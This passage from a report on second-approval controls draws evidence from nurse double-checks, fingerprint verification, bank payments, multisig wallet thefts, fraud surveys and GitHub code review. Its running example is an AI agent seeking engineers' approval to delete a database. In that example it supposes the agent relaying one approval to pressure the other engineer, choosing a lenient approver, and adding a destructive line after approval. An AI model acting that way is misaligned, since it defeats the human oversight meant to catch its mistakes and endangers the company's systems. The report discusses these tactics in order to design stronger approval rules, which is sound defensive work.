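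The theory also depends on jurors being unable to talk and on any split ending in acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model separately. In each case, it finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other voting rule. Mistrials help because a juror's vote also matters when everyone else votes to acquit, so jurors no longer have to assume that the others all saw evidence of guilt.

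One laboratory experiment supports the case for discussion before a decision. People who had to agree unanimously were more truthful with each other than people under majority rule, paid more attention to others' messages and more often reached the best decision. A company that requires unanimity might therefore have approvers discuss a split vote instead of treating it as a refusal, which each approver hesitates to cause. But discussion can also spread one person's mistake.

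### Second checks by nurses

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant effect, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rules. None of the 13 measured whether patients suffered less harm. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

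The review includes a 1992 trial of more than 129,000 doses, in which Australian wards switched between one nurse and two. Recorded errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses with the second nurse, a reduction of about 29%. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so it probably missed many errors. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* accepts that good studies are scarce but defends independent checks for selected high-risk drugs.

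Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient a drug that required either one check or two. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial.

| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
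| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

These gains are larger than independence alone would produce. Two independent checks that each catch 9% of errors would together catch 17%, and two that each catch 54% would catch 79%. Chance may explain some of the excess, since the dose figures come from only two pairs and seven pairs. The double-check group also gave insulin, while the other group gave midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the rule. Even so, two-thirds of the pairs who had to double-check missed the wrong dose.

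Hospital nurses often perform the second check without the independence that is supposed to make it useful. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, including one in which observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital, covering 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and told nurses not to share details beforehand. Nurses checked independently for only 36 of the 3,563, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse shared details with the other before the check, and the remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

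The primed checks seem to have prevented few errors. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, counting departures from preparation instructions and hospital policy as errors. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the researchers found no significant association between checking and errors. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence would have helped. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

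The results looked better where checking was optional. Nurses asked for a second check on about a quarter of those doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which suggests they sought help when they were unsure. A second person may pay more attention to a colleague's real question than to a routine signature. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so the checks may not have caused the lower error rate.

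A randomised simulation published in March 2026 tested independent checks directly. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, and each pair did both single and independent double-checks on sets of drugs that contained planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double-checks caught 77.7%. If the nurses' misses had been independent, pairs would have caught about 89%. In the model of shared failure, this shortfall corresponds to a c of about 20%.

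Some of that shortfall came from reduced effort. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% of errors alone and 67% in a double-check, a difference that could be due to chance. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in a double-check, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were independent. A company should therefore not assume that pairing two junior approvers gives it the benefit of a second judgment, even if neither sees the other's answer.

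Telling people to check more carefully does not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse made double-checks less likely. After a Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns tried lectures, feedback, posters and a standard procedure, the share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5%. The main reasons were that no second nurse was free or that nurses didn't want to interrupt a busy colleague.

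An American hospital had better results when it built the check into the routine pause before a procedure and into its electronic records. Two people verified the settings on 90% of infusion pumps, up from zero, and the second person caught four programming errors. Other successes in the review are harder to interpret. In one rehabilitation unit, a sticker for the second nurse's signature raised documented insulin checks from 35% to 72%, but the second nurse could have signed without checking.

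### Fingerprint examiners who knew the first answer

In forensic laboratories, a second examiner often verifies a fingerprint match. This safeguard failed after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI. A computer search returned 20 candidates, and an FBI examiner wrongly matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners confirmed the match, both knowing what the first had concluded.

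The Spanish police told the FBI in April that the prints did not match. The FBI kept to its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed outside examiner agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police then identified the print as that of an Algerian man, and the FBI withdrew its identification. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody.

An expert panel convened by the FBI concluded that the first examiner's seniority had made colleagues unlikely to disagree. The US Justice Department's inspector general also pointed to the unusual similarity between the two prints. A search through millions of prints returns the closest ones, so it is likely to turn up similar prints from innocent people. Hiding the first conclusion from the verifiers would have removed the pressure to agree, but they would still have compared the same two similar prints.

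People who know an earlier verdict do not always repeat it. The Spanish examiners knew the FBI's conclusion and rejected it. They worked for a different organisation and did not have to contradict a senior colleague.

Experiments with fingerprint examiners have also had mixed results. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues reported giving five experienced examiners pairs of prints that each had judged a match years earlier. They led the examiners to believe that the prints were the ones wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The sample was very small, though, and a notorious mistake is a stronger suggestion than an ordinary colleague's opinion.

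Glenn Langenburg and colleagues tested verification more directly in 2009 by telling some examiners what a previous examiner had supposedly concluded. These examiners gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than examiners who weren't told. But a wrong suggestion often led novices to a wrong answer. Expertise may therefore keep people from simply copying a colleague without making their answers independent of what the colleague said.

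In a larger 2011 study, 169 examiners compared prints without seeing each other's answers, and five of them made a total of six false identifications. The researchers found that a separate examination by a second person would have caught all six, along with most of the wrongly rejected matches. The study had no comparison group that saw the earlier answers, so it doesn't show how much hiding them helped.

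### What hiding earlier verdicts can fix

Hiding the first engineer's verdict from the second prevents the second from copying it. In the example where the second engineer copies half of all approvals, the pair would then pass 1% of bad requests instead of 5.5%. If a false summary causes the shared mistakes instead, the pair will pass 5.3% of bad requests whether or not the company hides the verdict.

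An approver can often infer an earlier verdict even when the first approver's name is removed from the screen. If the company asks engineers in turn and stops at the first refusal, the second engineer knows that the first said yes, because a refused request would have gone no further. Similarly, if a fingerprint laboratory verifies only matches, the verifier knows that the first examiner found one. The company can avoid this by asking both engineers at once, or by sending the second some requests that the first has refused.

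If the agent learns that one engineer has approved the deletion, it can also reveal this in its message to the other. The approval system should therefore hide each verdict from the agent, as well as from the other engineer, until both have answered.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second nurse work from the original order and finish before seeing the first nurse's check. They also suggest software that takes a separate calculation from each nurse and flags any difference. In the database case, each engineer could record which database the command will delete and who still uses it, then approve or refuse. A disagreement about either fact would stop the request even if both engineers had clicked "Approve".

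Once both engineers have committed to an answer, they should see each other's reasons. One may know something the other doesn't, for example that the company retired the database last week. Recording their private answers first preserves evidence of any disagreement, so the company can see whether the discussion corrected a mistake or only pressured a doubter to agree.

Hiding engineers' verdicts from each other does little to stop them from making less effort, because each still knows that someone else is looking. Planted test requests can help if the company scores each engineer separately, so that one engineer's refusal doesn't hide another's miss.

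Approvers need a second source of information to catch a false display. One engineer could read the agent's summary while the other checks the database's live connections without going through the agent. The company still has to check where each tool gets its data. If the connection monitor finds the database using the same wrong label that misled the agent, the second engineer will be inspecting the test copy.

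## Second and third approvals in payments and digital-asset transfers

In principle, maker-checker gives the second person a separate source of information. When a company pays a supplier, for example, the maker enters the payment and the checker compares it with the supplier's invoice.

The maker enters the account number, the amount and the date, and the system holds the payment. The checker compares each detail with the invoice and with the company's own record of the supplier's account, then accepts the entry or sends it back. A checker who finds a wrong account number should not correct it, because whoever changes a payment becomes its maker and someone else must check the change. Some banks use a "six-eye" procedure with two approvers besides the maker, in which a third person reviews both people's work and releases the money.

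The maker's approval does not count because it adds no information. The maker has already decided that the payment is right, or wants it to go through even though it is wrong. Suppose any two of five people must approve, each passes 10% of bad requests, and the maker is one of the five. If makers may approve their own requests, only one of the other four has to agree and 34% of bad requests pass, compared with 5.2% if two of the other four have to agree.

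Companies often require more approvers for larger payments. A company could pay bills of up to $1,000 on the maker's entry alone, require one approver up to $50,000 and require two above that. A wrong payment of $500,000 costs far more than one of $500 and may take no longer to review. But a maker can avoid the second approver by splitting a $60,000 payment into two of $30,000. The company can prevent this by applying the limits to the total it pays a supplier within a month.

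### Stripe's approval rules

The payments company Stripe lets customers write rules that require a second person's approval for actions in their own accounts. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an administrator picks an action, such as a refund, and can add conditions on the amount, who is asking, or how many requests arrive within a set time. Stripe then holds any matching action until a reviewer approves it.

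The administrator lists the reviewers by name or by role, and any one of them can approve. Stripe calls them "designated reviewers", but this report counts the rule as designated approval only if the administrator lists a single person, and as any-one approval otherwise. Users can't approve their own requests. A request expires if nobody approves it within 14 days. Stripe's guide describes no way to require two reviewers for a large payment and no limit on resubmitting a denied request.

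A thief who can't get a payment approved might try to change the company's account settings instead, for example by inviting an accomplice as an administrator or replacing the bank account that receives the company's money. Customers can require approval for both changes, and for any change to the approval rules.

Stripe customers can give an AI agent its own access key, tagged as an agent's. Unless the customer changes the default rules, a reviewer must approve the agent's refunds, subscription cancellations, currency conversions and most ways of sending money out. When the agent attempts one of these, Stripe returns an error and automatically files an approval request. The requester can attach a reason, which the reviewer should treat as the agent's claim and not as evidence.

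Stripe regards an agent's key as independent of the administrator, so it lets a business with only one user apply approval rules to agents but not to its owner. The owner can then catch an agent's mistake. But an intruder who takes over the owner's account faces no second approval, because the rules don't cover what the owner does directly.

### How three people approved Citibank's mistake

In August 2020, Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it handled Revlon's payments to the lenders. It meant to send them only $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent about $894 million in principal that was not due for another three years.

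The mistake began with a workaround in Flexcube, the bank's payment software. Some lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares in a new one, and Revlon had agreed to pay all the lenders the interest due so far. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the easiest way to do this in Flexcube was to enter the whole loan as paid off. Flexcube would then pay the interest, and staff would direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal bookkeeping account, so that none of it left the bank.

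Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless someone overrode that default. To override it, staff had to enter the wash account in three separate fields. In his 2021 court opinion, Judge Jesse Furman found that all three people in the six-eye procedure believed one field was enough. The maker filled in that field. The checker reviewed the entry and emailed the approver that the principal was going to the wash account, and the approver agreed.

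As the checker completed the transaction, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to confirm. The warning didn't give the amount. The checker had reason to expect such a warning, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

The three approvals were not independent, even though the maker and checker worked for a contractor in India and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. In the model of shared failure, this payment was in the share c that every approver gets wrong, and a fourth person with the same belief would have approved it too. The checker made matters worse by emailing the approver what the entry would do before the approver had looked at it.

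The mistake was in where the money went. Each lender received the correct amount to the penny, so comparing the figures with Revlon's debt would not have revealed the mistake. A screen showing the total about to leave the bank would have helped, because that total was more than 100 times the intended $7.8 million. It would also have been safer for Flexcube to keep money inside the bank by default until someone entered an outside destination, because an incomplete entry would then have delayed a payment instead of sending one.

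Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million, arguing that they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would make such a bad mistake. Furman ruled in their favour. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* reports that an appeals court unanimously reversed the decision in September 2022, so Citibank could recover the money.

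### Wallets that need several keys

A bank can ask a court to undo a mistake, but owners of digital assets such as bitcoin often can't, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet can sign a transfer, and no central operator can reverse it once the network has accepted it. Many organisations therefore keep large sums in a *multi-signature wallet*, which has n keys and pays out only when k of them sign the same transaction.

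Someone proposes a transfer. Each signer reads it on a screen and signs it with a key, often on a separate device called a hardware wallet. A program on the blockchain, the shared record of transactions, counts the valid signatures and carries out the transfer once it has the required number. If the person who proposes the transfer also holds a key and signs, a wallet that requires two of five signatures provides only one independent check.

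The program enforces the quorum exactly, so nobody can use persuasion to get one signature accepted instead of two. But it checks only that the right keys were used to sign, not whether a thief was using them or whether their owners understood what they were signing.

### Honest signers who approved the wrong thing

Attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025, even though at least three people had to sign the transaction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that the attackers targeted Safe{Wallet}, the multi-signature service Bybit used, and altered what the signers saw on their screens. The signers thought they were approving an ordinary transfer but authorised a different transaction. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

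The Bybit theft did not require a dishonest signer or a lost key, and more signers would not have helped if they had all read the same altered screen. The signers had the best chance of catching the fraud on their hardware wallets, which did not depend on the altered web page. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers approved without verifying the full details there. A company could make this check easier by having one signer decode the transaction into plain language with separate software, on a computer that never loads the wallet's website.

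Drift, a trading platform, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. Any action by its five-member Security Council needed two approvals. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* describes how the attackers tricked two members into signing transactions that handed over administrative control of Drift. The attackers could then use a fake token as collateral and drain the funds. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift's description of the attack as a rapid takeover of the council's powers.

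The attackers could collect the two signatures at different times. A transaction on Solana, the blockchain that Drift used, normally expires after about 90 seconds. But Solana has a feature that lets people sign in advance, and the security company BlockSec (2026) found that the approvals obtained this way stayed valid indefinitely. The attackers prepared for weeks before using them.

Approvals that never expire weaken a quorum because an attacker can collect them one at a time. Letting old approvals stand while an agent keeps asking has the same effect. A 90-second limit can be impractical for people in different time zones, but a one-day limit would still force an attacker to deceive both members in that time. Stripe's 14-day limit is looser, but this matters less because Stripe needs only one approval.

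Drift's rule also required no more signatures to hand over the whole platform than for any other council action. Changing who controls the money can do more damage than any single payment, so it should require more approvals.

### Keys that were not separate

Other thieves got hold of the keys. StablR, which issues digital currency, let any one of three keys create new coins. In May 2026, an attacker with one key created $10 million worth and got about $3 million out of them, according to *Multisig hack timeline*, which the security company QuillAudits compiled from public reports. Because any one key was enough, the two extra keys added no protection and gave the attacker two more targets.

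Humanity Protocol, a digital identity project, required three signatures on its wallets, one with five keys and one with six. QuillAudits reports that all the keys were on one laptop. An attacker who controlled the laptop took $36 million in June. Because control of the laptop was enough to supply every signature, requiring three gave no more protection than requiring one.

Even a requirement for 100 signers can fail in this way. Chainflip, a service for exchanging one digital asset for another, splits its signing key among 150 computers, and 100 of them must take part in each signature. It lost $12 million in November 2026 in a transaction signed with that key. White notes in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that each computer should have had only a portion of the key, and that the service replaces the key every three days. Chainflip said it had identified how the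 key was exposed but did not publish its findings. If the complete key, or enough of its pieces, was accessible in one place, the number of computers made little difference.

### The largest theft on record

Attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026 without needing to deceive a group of signers. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some of their money in wallets that pay customers' withdrawals without a person's approval, and that Binance's own systems signed every transfer the attackers wrote. Most of the money left in about twenty minutes. Binance's account, reported in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026), involves a compromised employee computer and an internal AI tool.

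A person can't approve every withdrawal at that scale. The wallet at the centre of the theft has made 18.9 million outgoing transactions, and checking each for 30 seconds would take more than 157,000 hours. An exchange can instead limit how much the automatic system may pay out in an hour and require several people to approve anything beyond that. Customers would sometimes wait longer on busy days, but the limit would cap how much an attacker could take before a person had to agree.

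The same approach works for smaller organisations. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, gives the example of a treasury with $20 million. If its everyday signing system can move only $1 million and the rest needs a separate approval process, a breach of the everyday system exposes $1 million instead of $20 million, even if breaches are just as likely. But if the second process uses the same computers or website as the first, one attack may defeat both.

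In the two largest multi-signature thefts covered here, Bybit and Drift, honest signers approved transactions they had misunderstood. At StablR and Humanity Protocol, one stolen key or one laptop was enough to make the theft possible. These cases can't show how often multi-signature wallets fail, because the news reports thefts but usually not transactions that a careful signer refused.

### Fraud losses with and without controls

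Fraud surveys look like a better source because they compare organisations that have a safeguard with organisations that don't. The largest is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate fraud by employees, managers and owners. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. For each of 18 controls, it compares the median loss at victim organisations that had the control with the median loss at those that didn't.

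Dual approval is not one of the 18. The closest is probably management review, in which a manager looks over transactions or accounts, though perhaps only after the money has gone.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
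| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% |
| External audit of financial statements | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

Organisations with management review also detected fraud sooner, after a median of 10 months instead of 18. Review plausibly caused some of the difference, because a manager who looks at payments can stop a theft while it is still small.

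But all 18 controls, including job rotation and mandatory leave, were associated with lower losses, and some of the differences are too large for the control itself to explain. Victim organisations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one, even though a code can't stop a payment. Only 12% of victims had no code, and they probably lacked other safeguards too. Much of the difference may therefore come from how well an organisation is run, and the same may be true of management review.

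Organisation size accounts for part of this pattern. Only 41% of victims with fewer than 100 employees had management review, compared with 79% of larger ones, and the small organisations had the highest median loss. But size can't easily explain the whole gap, because the medians for the four size groups ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000, much less than the difference between organisations with and without review.

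A second problem is that the survey covered only victims of fraud. If a second approver prevents a fraud completely, there is no case to report, so the figures measure how much victims lose, not how often fraud happens. This can make a good control look harmful. Suppose three employees at similar companies try to steal $10,000, $50,000 and $400,000. Without a second approver, all three succeed and the median loss is $50,000. If a second approver would have stopped the two smaller thefts, only the $400,000 theft appears in the survey, and the median loss with the control is eight times as high.

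The error can also go the other way, because a review that uncovers many petty thefts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed lowers the median loss without preventing any theft. On its summary page, ACFE therefore describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses, although the full report also states that having a control reduced losses by more than a third on average.

Other figures in the survey are consistent with the idea that second approvals matter, but do not prove it. Payment tampering, such as forging a cheque, appeared in 18% of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 8% at larger ones. Small organisations have fewer people to share the steps of making a payment. Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for one person acting alone. This may be because accomplices can approve each other's requests, or because large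 frauds take more people to carry out.

The investigators blamed 19% of the frauds mainly on someone overriding an existing control. The median loss caused by owners and executives was more than nine times that caused by ordinary employees. A second approval offers little protection from an executive who can waive it or order a subordinate to give it.

### Why prevented losses leave few records

Nobody investigates a fraud that a checker prevents during routine work. The checker returns a payment with a wrong account number, the maker corrects it, and neither knows whether the number was a mistake or an attempted theft. If an employee never tries to steal because a colleague would see the payment, there is no record of that either.

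Stripe's approval software logs each request that a reviewer approves or denies, so a company can count its denials. But a denied payment may have been legitimate, and the log can't include attempts that the rule discouraged.

Comparing the number of frauds at companies with and without dual approval would avoid some of these problems, but fraud is too rare for a small study. Suppose one company in 100 suffers a payment fraud each year, and a second approver would prevent half of these frauds. In a one-year study of 1,000 companies with the rule and 1,000 without it, we would expect five frauds in the first group and ten in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Companies that choose dual approval may also differ from the rest, so the study would ideally assign the rule at random.

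A single company can learn more by planting test payments among the real ones. Sending some of these to one approver and others to two would show how many more errors a second approver catches. Some of the test payments should have the right amount but the wrong destination, because an approver who only compares amounts would have missed Citibank's mistake.

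## Code review and who may approve a change to software

Software teams keep better records of second approvals than payment departments do. When a reviewer catches a mistake, the comment and the corrected code usually stay in the project's history, so researchers can count the mistakes reviewers find.

A team keeps its code in a *repository*, which stores every past version of every file. To change the code, an author edits a separate copy, called a *branch*, and proposes the result to the team. On GitHub, a widely used repository host, the proposal is called a *pull request* and shows the lines the author added and removed. Colleagues comment, the author revises, and once someone approves, the author *merges* the change into the main branch, from which the company builds its product.

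Code review usually follows any-one approval, where one approval is enough and can come from anyone with write access to the repository except the author. If the agent proposes a change to the script that deletes old databases, any of the five engineers can approve it, and the agent can choose whom to ask. A false approval may do more damage here than it would for a single deletion, because the script will repeat the mistake every time it runs.

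### Required approvals and code owners

An administrator can require a set number of approvals before a change reaches a protected branch, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Requiring two approvals creates a quorum, but they can come from anyone who can write to the repository, so the rule becomes more lenient as the company hires more engineers.

Reviewers can also object by requesting changes. If an administrator objects, the change can't be merged until that administrator approves it. But if the objecting reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection, unless the company restricts who may do this. By default, administrators can also bypass the protection rules, so an intruder with one administrator's account can merge a change without any approvals.

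GitHub blocks one kind of approver shopping. An author can't get round an objection by opening a second pull request for the same *commit* (a saved set of changes) while the first is still open. The block doesn't cover a new commit, even if it differs by only one character. Until 2023, GitHub could also combine approvals from different pull requests, so a change could reach a protected branch without an approved pull request, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

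*Code owners* look closer to designated approval. A file in the repository lists who is responsible for which parts of the code, and a company can require an owner's approval for changes to those parts. But if the file lists two owners for a part, either can approve, as GitHub's *About code owners* explains. Naming two database experts as owners stops the other three engineers from approving the agent's script, but only one of the experts has to review it.

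The list of owners can also fail without anyone noticing. If an administrator misspells an owner's name, GitHub assigns no owner, and anyone with write permission can then approve the change. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default would require GitHub to block the change instead. The list needs an owner too, or an author could get a lenient colleague to approve a new list and then use it to pass the change they actually want.

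Companies can now require two experts to agree on a change. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that requires a specific number of approvals from named teams for chosen files. A company could require two approvals from its database team for the clean-up script and leave other files under the ordinary rule. GitCode, another code host, has a switch that lets any one owner approve a change when it is on and requires all owners to approve when it is off, according to its *Code Owners Review Settings*.

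### Changes made after the approval

An author can often keep editing a pull request after a colleague has approved it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could use this to slip in dangerous code just before the merge. (OpenSSF is an industry group that works on the security of open-source software.)

GitHub offers two optional remedies. One cancels existing approvals whenever the proposed change is altered. The other keeps them but requires approval of the latest edit by someone other than the person who made it. This also stops a reviewer from adding code to a colleague's pull request and then supplying the only approval.

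Suppose the company requires two approvals and each engineer approves 10% of bad changes. The agent waits for both approvals, then adds a line that deletes the live database. If the approvals still count and nobody has to review the edit, the line always gets through. If one engineer has to approve the latest edit, the line gets through 10% of the time. If the edit cancels both approvals, both engineers must review the change again, and the line gets through 1% of the time if they err independently. GitHub presents the weaker remedy, approval of the latest edit, as a compromise for complex changes with many reviewers, where cancelling every approval would take a lot of time.

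### What "two trusted persons" means in SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that lets users of a program check how it was made. Version 1.2 has four levels for source code. The highest requires two-party review, meaning that two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation to propose and approve changes.

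Level 4 requires two-party review, but the person who uploads the change can be one of the two. An employee's change therefore needs one other reviewer, as with maker-checker in a bank, while an outsider's change needs two trusted reviewers. Level 4 is weaker against an insider than "two-party review" suggests, although it does stop an insider from acting alone.

Under SLSA, the approval must cover the final version, so edits made during the review need review too. The approval applies to only one context, such as one branch of one repository. If two engineers approve the agent's script for a test system, moving it to the production branch requires a new review. Reviewers must also be able to see clearly what accepting the change would do, which for text files means a display of the differences. SLSA only recommends a readable display for images and compiled programs.

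An organisation has to show that it enforced these rules continuously. If it switches off review to rush through one change, it can claim two-party review only from a later version onwards. This helps address GitHub's exemption for administrators, because outsiders can see when the protection lapsed.

SLSA lets a *trusted robot* merge changes without two-party review. One example is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a program uses. SLSA requires that no single person be able to influence a trusted robot's identity or code. An AI coding agent fits this exception poorly, because whoever writes its instructions can change what it produces without touching its code.

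### The xz backdoor

Requiring a second approval offers little protection when a project has hardly anyone to give it. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, as an unpaid hobby. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over some of the work. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the right to publish new versions.

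In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems.

Under SLSA's two-person rule, Collin would have had to approve Jia Tan's changes. That would have given him a chance to object, but he might well have missed the danger. Jia Tan hid the malicious program in what looked like test data, which a reviewer can't read as text. Code that activated it was in the release packages but not in the repository, so even a careful review of the repository would have missed it. Building each release automatically from the reviewed code would have left that code out.

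The decisive approval in the xz attack was the one that made Jia Tan a maintainer. Code ownership would not have helped, because Jia Tan could have been an owner, and neither would cancelling old approvals after an edit, because the attack didn't depend on a late edit. Requiring several established maintainers to agree to such a promotion would have made the pressure on Collin less effective, but xz did not have several maintainers. Other projects or companies that relied on xz could have supplied a second person.

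### How many reviewers are enough

The best experiment on the number of reviewers is almost 30 years old. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes how professional developers at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, inspected new code for a real product. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of code got one, two or four reviewers besides its author, and which developers from a pool of 11 would review it. They collected data on 88 inspections over 18 months.

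Two reviewers found as many defects as four, and a single reviewer found fewer. SLSA's minimum for an employee's change is an author and one reviewer, the arrangement that found the fewest defects.

The evidence for a second reviewer is limited, however. Only seven inspections used a single reviewer in a single session, because the researchers dropped that arrangement when it did badly. Stopping after a bad start can exaggerate a difference. But detection rates fell as the experiment went on, which should have favoured those early inspections. In their abstract, Porter and colleagues say more cautiously that the arrangements they tried did not significantly affect how many defects reviewers found.

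Four reviewers did no better than two, even though reviewers seldom found the same defects. In the typical inspection, whether by two people or four, no two reviewers reported the same defect when reading alone. Reviewers in the larger groups also found as many defects each as those in the smaller groups, so four people should have found about twice as many as two. But when the groups met to agree on a list, the larger ones threw out more of their members' reports. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of those reports were correct.

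If so, the company lost some of the benefit of extra reviewers when it combined their findings. An approval system can avoid this by recording each reviewer's concerns before any discussion and making the author answer every one. Answering them all takes time, because only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while reading alone turned out to be real defects, and many of the others were about style.

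Later practice also settled on two reviewers. *Convergent contemporary software peer review practices* (Rigby and Bird, 2013) compared projects at Microsoft, AMD and Google with open-source projects and found that a typical review had two active reviewers besides the author. Authors at Microsoft usually invited three or four reviewers, but only two took part. Reviews with more active reviewers had only slightly more comments and no more rounds of revision.

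Rigby and Bird conclude that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects. Most projects did not record defects, however, so the data show how many reviewers teams used but not how many defects they missed. The study also excluded reviews in which nobody responded, so the typical figure of two applies only to changes that got a response. Teams did not treat two as a fixed limit. A change's author or reviewers sometimes invited more people after a first round, for example because the change looked risky. This uses people's time better than requiring four reviewers for everything.

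The median change was 44 lines at AMD and on Google's Android project, compared with 263 at Lucent, and the median review took less than a day, compared with about ten working days at Lucent. The Lucent result may not carry over exactly to these smaller reviews, because a second reader may add less when a change is short enough for one person to understand fully.

Reviewers' engagement with a change may matter more than their approval. In 2014, Shane McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that parts of the code where few changes were reviewed had up to two additional defects after release, while parts where reviewers participated little had up to five. Signs of low participation included developers approving their own changes, very fast approvals and reviews without discussion. The study was observational, so other problems in the neglected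 code may explain some of the defects. Even so, a company that counts only approvals would miss low participation, because it would count rushed and careful approvals equally.

### When an AI wrote the code

All these studies assume that the author understands the change. A person who writes 44 lines has had to think about each one, so the author and one reviewer are two people who know the code. If an AI writes the lines and an engineer uploads them without reading them, the reviewer may be the only person who knows what they do. Under SLSA's rule, the uploader and the reviewer still count as two trusted persons, because the rule doesn't require the uploader to have written the change.

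GitHub has a stricter rule for changes that its own AI agent, Copilot, submits. An engineer who asks Copilot for a change can review it, but their approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This treats the engineer as the author and stops them from using Copilot to get around a requirement for two people. Copying Copilot's code into their own pull request wouldn't remove the need for a colleague's approval, because the engineer would then be its author.

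Since September 2026, Copilot has also been able to approve changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the feature, which is in public preview and off by default. If an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts towards the required number. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval just as it would a person's.

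The table shows how many people must have written or read a change if the company requires one approval, assuming that people read what they approve.

| Who wrote the change | Who submitted it | Who approved it | People who must know the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | The same engineer | A colleague | 2 |
| Copilot | Copilot | A colleague | 1 |
| An AI | An engineer | A colleague | 1 |
| An engineer | The same engineer | Copilot | 1 |
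| An AI | An engineer | Copilot | 0 |

In the last row, a change can reach customers without any person having read it. The engineer may have read it before submitting it, but the rule doesn't require this. Requiring two approvals raises each figure by one if the extra approval comes from another person.

Copilot may be at least as good a reviewer as a person. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But GitHub's setting is a problem because it lets Copilot's approval replace a person's. Suppose an engineer approves 10% of bad changes, Copilot approves 20%, and their errors are independent. If the change's author asks both, 28% of bad changes get through when either approval is enough, compared with 2% when both are required.

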